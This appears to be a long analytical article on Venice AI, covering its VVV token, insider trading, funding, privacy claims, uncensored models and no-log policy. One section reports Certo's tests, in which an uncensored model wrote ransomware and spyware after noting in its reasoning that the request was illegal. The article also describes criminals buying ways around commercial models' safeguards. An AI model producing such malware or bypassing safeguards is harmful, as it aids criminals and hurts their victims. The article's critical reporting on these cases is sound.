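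Aerodrome confirmed the core of this. It said its monitoring had flagged the timing of some trades within 30 minutes and it had suspended two contributors within three hours of the launch. Olatunji reports that Voorhees praised Aerodrome for its openness and said it had notified Venice immediately. There is little doubt that insiders traded ahead of the public, although a suspension is not a legal finding. The evidence points to Aerodrome's people, not Venice's. It is less clear that the allegations caused the whole fall, because Venice had also just given free tokens to thousands of people who could sell them.

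A separate complaint did concern Venice, whose team had received 2.5 million tokens at launch and sold a million of them. In March the team bought back a million tokens and burned them to "resolve any lingering doubts", Tikta reports. In July 2026 Voorhees said that neither the company nor the team had sold any VVV, according to The Block's *Venice AI raises $65 million Series A at $1 billion equity valuation* (2026). That seems to conflict with the team's earlier sale. In The Defiant's *Venice Raises $65M Series A at $1B Valuation Led by Dragonfly*, Voorhees makes the claim only for the company, and this narrower claim may be true.

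### The 2026 funding round

VVV later fell below a dollar, recovered during 2026 and reached a record high that September. It traded at $21.32 on 3 December, according to DefiLlama.

On 1 July 2026 Venice announced its first outside investment, $65 million at a $1 billion valuation, led by the crypto investment firm Dragonfly. Coinbase's venture arm also invested, as did Archetype, whose essay supporting Venice closely follows Voorhees's argument. The investors received 8.98% of the company, 1.5 million VVV and the right to buy 5 million more for about $66.5 million. They cannot sell any of these tokens for the first year, and can then sell them gradually as they are released over the next three years.

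Critics said the deal priced the tokens too low. Voorhees replied that it could bring in $131 million for 6.5 million tokens, according to The Defiant's *ShapeShift's Voorhees Defends Venice Token Terms After Critics Call Deal Underpriced*. That comes to about $20 a token, well above the market price of $13.80 at the time, but the calculation assigns no value to the 8.98% stake in the company. At the announced valuation, that stake would be worth about $90 million.

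Venice said it had reached 3 million users in April and had become profitable in the first quarter. At the token launch, it had claimed 400,000 registered users. The Block reported that Venice's annualized revenue was more than $70 million but gave no source.

Some of the new money is for Venice's first data center. This could help privacy a little, because prompts in private mode would no longer have to go to an outside GPU operator.

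### What the token does for privacy

VVV has no effect on who can read a prompt. According to the crypto site Yellow, cryptography secures token balances and staking positions in this scheme, but users have to trust Venice for the rest, including the service itself and its privacy claims. The crypto investor Eric Wall made a similar objection on launch day. Voorhees had posted that when people used the Chinese model DeepSeek through Venice, "none of it is going anywhere". Wall correctly replied that the prompts went to GPU providers, each of which could read them in full.

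The token can make it harder to link a payment to a name. A card payment identifies the customer to Venice and the bank, while a wallet shows only an address. Staking also reveals less than paying for each request, because the stake is public but the requests that draw on it leave no record on the blockchain. According to Blockchain.News' *DIEM Tokenomics Explained* (2026), Voorhees listed "pseudonymous privacy" among DIEM's benefits in January 2026. That privacy lasts only until somebody connects the pseudonym to the person using it, which exposes everything they have done under it.

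Linking a wallet to its owner is often easy. Many people buy tokens on an exchange such as Coinbase, which checks their identity and can see which address they withdraw to. Venice keeps wallet identifiers together with IP addresses and timestamps. Anyone can look through the blockchain, whereas strangers can't see a card statement. DefiLlama lists about 40 wallets that received tokens from Venice's treasury, with the amount each one has staked. Anyone who learned that a particular wallet belonged to a Venice engineer could quickly look up that person's holdings.

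Venice did not need its own token to offer whatever privacy a wallet provides. It accepted payment over a blockchain in May 2024, eight months before VVV existed, and x402 works with a dollar-pegged token today. VVV lets people own capacity in advance, lets Venice reward early users, and gives many people a stake in Venice's success.

VVV holders have no vote and own no part of the company, but they gain when the token's price rises. Venice spends some of its revenue on buying VVV and burning it, which permanently removes it from supply. According to NHI Mgmt Group, a security consultancy, each new subscription triggers a purchase of $2, $5 or $10, depending on the plan. Demand for the token therefore rises slightly whenever fear of surveillance leads someone to subscribe.

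Venice itself held more than 30 million VVV in July, which would be worth about $640 million at the December price. An 11% rise in the price would add as much to the paper value of that holding as Venice takes in over a year. VVV reached its record high in September 2026, the same month as the dispute over OpenAI and the mathematicians' drafts. The timing is not evidence that the dispute caused the record, but it shows how people who hold the token can benefit from bad news about a large lab.

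None of this makes the argument for private AI wrong, and Voorhees was making it before there was a token to sell. OpenAI has a much larger financial interest in persuading people that their data is safe with it. But a token also gives a financial interest to tens of thousands of people beyond the company's staff and investors, who can post about surveillance without mentioning what they own.

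## Uncensored models, their critics and Voorhees's replies

The questions a model will answer depend on which model the user picks, not on encryption or a pseudonymous wallet. Most of the models Venice has added recently are ordinary ones. Venice's *Changelog* (2026) lists about 40 new text models between late May and the end of August 2026, and none has "uncensored" in its name. Many are closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Venice's API now tells developers which models count as uncensored. Its default model for developers is GLM 5.2, a standard model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

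### What "uncensored" means on Venice

Venice Uncensored is the model that best fits the word "uncensored". Venice made it with Dolphin, a developer of such models, from an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters by the French company Mistral. AI companies usually train chat models to follow instructions but decline some of them. Dolphin and Venice kept the instruction-following and removed most of the refusals. According to Phala's *Venice Uncensored 24B* (2026), the model also lets users control the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the first question.

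The figures for the model's refusal rate come from people promoting it. OpenRouter (2025) advertised a rate of 2.2%, against 71% for Claude and 64% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The test must have used questions that mainstream models tend to refuse, since Claude plainly doesn't turn down seven in ten ordinary requests. A later version refused none of more than 4,000 such questions, according to TAO Daily's *OpenAI's Worst Nightmare Just Shipped using Bittensor*. These figures measure willingness to answer, not the quality of the answers.

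Venice still blocks some content. Paying subscribers can switch off its Mature Filter, according to the help page *How do I disable the Mature Filter?*. Evidence of other limits comes mainly from user complaints. In *Venice incorrectly flagging image prompts as inappropriate when using Z-Image Turbo only*, a user who had asked for pictures of adults quotes the reply that the model "is tuned for adult content and cannot generate images that may include children". Another user, in *Learn the difference between mainstream photo editing and stop blocking content*, was retouching the cover of a mainstream film from 1991 when Venice reported a policy violation. Both posts are anonymous, but they are consistent with Venice's changelog, which mentions moderation blocks, a review of agents that users want to publish and a way to report content.

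Venice cannot loosen the restrictions on the closed models it resells. The help page *Why are my videos being blocked?* attributes these models' video blocks to their makers' content policies and names OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo as particularly strict. A customer who uses Claude through Venice likewise gets Claude's refusals. But when moderation blocks a request, Venice now suggests a different model, so the user may need only one click to get past a refusal.

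### What Certo tested

The best-known criticism of Venice comes from Certo, a company that sells software for detecting spyware on phones. Taylor reported in *Unleashed AI* that people on hacking forums were recommending Venice, and that it had produced a phishing email, a program that records keystrokes, ransomware and Android spyware when Certo's staff asked for them. KnowBe4, which trains companies' employees in security, repeated the warning in *New Unrestricted AI Tool Can Assist in Cybercrime* (2025).

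The model wrote the ransomware but attached a note about ethics. In the spyware test, it acknowledged in its visible reasoning that the request was illegal and unethical, then concluded that its instructions required an answer to any query, "even if it's offensive or harmful". An anonymous Venice user describes different instructions in *"Removing the system prompt" does not completely remove venice.ai's system prompt*. In that account, Venice's standing instructions forbid sexual content involving minors and tell models to deny requests that incite or involve violence. Both accounts could be accurate, since Venice can change its instructions over time and from model to model. Models are also unreliable when they describe their own instructions.

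Certo showed that Venice would write such material when asked. Whether the material worked is less clear, because Taylor does not report any attempt to run the programs or try the email on anyone, and calls the spyware "near-complete". Taylor also describes how ChatGPT would respond to the same spyware request, but does not report that anyone tried it. The evidence that Venice is popular on forums is a handful of quotations, at least one of which reads much like Venice's own advertising. Certo also had a product to sell, and its article includes an advertisement that names Venice as a threat and Certo's app as the remedy.

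Taylor's argument about price is better. Criminals had paid hundreds or thousands of euros for WormGPT and FraudGPT, chatbots marketed specifically for crime, while Venice cost $18 a month. Katalin Parti, a cybercrime researcher at Virginia Tech whom Taylor quotes, expects accessible AI tools to bring in lone amateurs as well as organized scammers.

Research on which AI models criminals use only partly supports the concern about Venice. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* reports that at the end of 2025 the criminal market still relied mostly on commercial AI platforms, through sellers who offer ways around the safeguards. ReliaQuest, another security company, reviewed dark-web forums and also found people manipulating mainstream models, but it saw some moving to uncensored open-weight ones. Criminals who pay to get around a commercial model's safeguards when uncensored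 models are cheap presumably think the commercial model is better.

The tasks Certo chose were realistic, however. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that criminals mainly use AI to speed up routine work, such as drafting phishing messages, debugging code and translating what victims write. A mediocre model can do much of this. By late 2025, the Google Threat Intelligence Group had not seen state-backed hackers or influence campaigns gain "breakthrough capabilities" from AI. Models have since become much better at breaking into networks, so that finding is less reassuring now.

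### Sexual images

The harm is easier to see with images, although the main case concerns another company. In January 2026 Elon Musk's xAI stopped its chatbot Grok from making sexualized images of real people. Critics had complained that the company was letting users victimize women and children, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Venice resells xAI's image and video generators in its private mode. The limits Bloomberg describes applied to users of the social network X, and it is unclear whether they also apply to Venice's customers.

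Children can also use Venice. AirDroid, which sells parental-control software, says in *Is Venice AI Safe?* that Venice's terms set a minimum age of 13, but its reviewer encountered no age check, with or without an account. Generating explicit material does require a paid subscription, which will stop some children.

### What a provider without logs cannot do

The objection to keeping no records is separate, and would apply to Venice even if all its models were strict. A Pennsylvania case illustrates the concern. xAI's automated systems flagged 37 image files that somebody uploaded or shared through Grok in April 2026. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children forwarded seven tips, and detectives traced the account's email and IP addresses to a man's home. They searched his phone and, according to the district attorney, found computer-generated files depicting minors. He now faces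 felony charges, WPXI's *Pennsylvania man accused of creating AI-generated child pornography faces federal charges* (2026) reports. Two days before announcing the charges, the district attorney had expanded a lawsuit against technology companies. The suit accuses Grok's makers of failing to take child-safety precautions.

The case supports scanning and reporting, but does little to justify storing everybody's conversations for years. Software can flag an image when it arrives, and the detectives then worked from account records of a kind that Venice also keeps. A company could keep the flagged files, report them and delete everything else.

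Venice keeps chat history in the user's browser, so police might still find evidence on a suspect's device, but they would not have a tip from the company prompting them to search it. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material once they know about it but does not require them to search for it, and a company that cannot see its users' files will seldom know.

Repeated abuse is harder to catch without records. Venice keeps timestamps and token counts, so it could notice an account that reached the daily limit of 10,000 text requests for paying customers. It could not tell whether the account was being used to answer customers' emails or to write phishing messages. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models is meant to close this gap.

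Each follow-up question on Venice includes the earlier conversation, so even without a log, a model can detect that a user has been writing about suicide for an hour and urge that person to get help, if its training has left it with that tendency. But no employee can look at the conversation afterward, notice that it was the fifth such conversation that week or call anyone.

Keeping no logs also makes it hard to find out how much harm uncensored models do. Google can publish research on misuse partly because it investigates the campaigns it disrupts. Venice could not write a similar report about its own customers, so a small number of known cases would be weak evidence that misuse is rare. Voorhees maintains that prompts have no victims, but Venice would rarely learn of one because it keeps no logs.

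### Voorhees's replies

For text, Voorhees's claim that a prompt has no victim is close to how the law treats books. If a poisoner uses a chemistry textbook, courts punish the poisoner. A phishing email harms no one until someone sends it, and sending it is already a crime.

The reply fails for sexual images of children, because possessing them is itself an offense and is one of the charges in the Pennsylvania case. Venice blocks such images, which suggests that it accepts this exception. The reply is also weak for sexual images of real adults. Most of the damage happens only after someone shares the picture, but the person in it has no say at any stage, and thousands of people may have a copy by the time she learns of it.

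The pencil comparison also fits badly with Voorhees's own prediction about agents. Venice already has an agentic chat mode that uses Venice's tools to carry out tasks in several steps. If an agent writes a phishing email and sends it, the user no longer has to make a separate decision to commit the crime after the email is written. The comparison was reasonable for a chatbot that only produces text, but it doesn't cover an agent that also acts.

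His other reply is to ask who decides what gets filtered, and this has some merit. CPO Magazine notes that Venice does not market itself to criminals, and that the large companies' restrictions go beyond hacking and terrorism to what speech is acceptable. Those broader restrictions create demand from people with no criminal purpose. Filters also make mistakes, as the owner of the film cover found.

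But a person can dislike a company's filter on political opinions and still want one on ransomware. To connect the two, Voorhees would have to argue that a company that filters malware will eventually extend the filter to opinions, perhaps because a government demands it. That may well happen, but he offers little evidence for this prediction.

Abliteration.ai sells businesses an unrestricted model with a gateway where each customer sets its own rules and audits its own use, according to its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*. This takes the filter away from the AI company, as Voorhees wants. It works well for a bank worried about how its staff use the model, but it doesn't stop a customer who is a scammer.

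### Whether the models would be available anyway

Defenders of uncensored models can also argue that the weights are public, so models would remain available even if Venice refused to host them. This is nearly true of Venice Uncensored. Dolphin's *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF* offers a version that was once the default for all Venice users, in a file format for ordinary computers. With 24 billion parameters, it is small enough to run on a good gaming PC.

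A model of that size is also far from the frontier. Venice hosts an Alibaba model a hundred times as large. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, and unrestricted versions of strong open models follow quickly. Zhipu's GLM 5.3 reached Venice in August 2026, and abliteration.ai already sells an unrestricted version. A closed lab's refusals therefore delay people's access to similar abilities without such refusals, probably by less than a year or two. The delay is worthwhile if software makers use it to fix the flaws that a new model can find.

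Hosting also matters more for the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run them. Almost everyone can use the published weights only once a company offers the model through a website. That company adds some risk, mostly from the amateurs Parti has in mind, because a well-funded criminal group could rent the machines itself.

The best evidence that hosts matter comes from Civitai, a site for sharing image models that people had repeatedly used to make sexual content of others without their consent. Under pressure from payment processors and new laws, Civitai banned models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* presents the ban as a serious setback for those who make such content. Copies of the models surely survive elsewhere, so the setback suggests that hosting still matters. Venice is less exposed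 to pressure from payment processors, since its customers can now pay for monthly subscriptions in cryptocurrency.

### Privacy without uncensored models, and the reverse

Companies already sell every combination of the two promises:

| | The model refuses some requests | The model refuses few or none |
|---|---|---|
| **The provider stores chats** | ChatGPT with ordinary settings | Orrevan |
| **The provider promises not to** | OpenAI's business service with ZDR; GLM 5.2 with E2EE on Venice | Venice Uncensored; abliteration.ai |

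According to its *Private Intelligence*, Orrevan is a service hosted in Frankfurt that advertises models without filters and encrypts each message before storing it. Encrypted storage protects customers if a thief takes the disks, but whether it protects them from Orrevan or a court depends on who holds the keys.

Venice's most private models aren't always the ones that refuse least. In the summer of 2026 Venice withdrew at least two uncensored models that ran in TEEs, including Venice Uncensored 24B, while adding standard models with E2EE. Phala lists Venice Uncensored on its own TEE service.

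Because the two choices are separate, a provider could filter prompts that none of its staff can read. A filter running beside the model inside the TEE would read each decrypted prompt, block it or let it through, and store nothing. Attestation would let outsiders confirm this.

Such a checker could stop many requests for sexual images of children. But if it didn't report them to anyone, the person who asked could try another service. It would also miss abuse spread across requests that each look innocent. The TEE could keep an encrypted count of suspicious requests for each account, but that count is a small log, and someone has to decide what happens when it gets high. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is a compromise of this kind.

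Outsiders need to see the checker's code to trust it, but anyone who has the code can privately test harmful prompts against it until one gets through. Mistakes would also be hard to correct, because the company could not look at a wrongly blocked film cover unless the customer sent it in. Someone who wants only privacy might accept all this, but Voorhees presumably would not, since somebody would still be choosing what the checker blocks.
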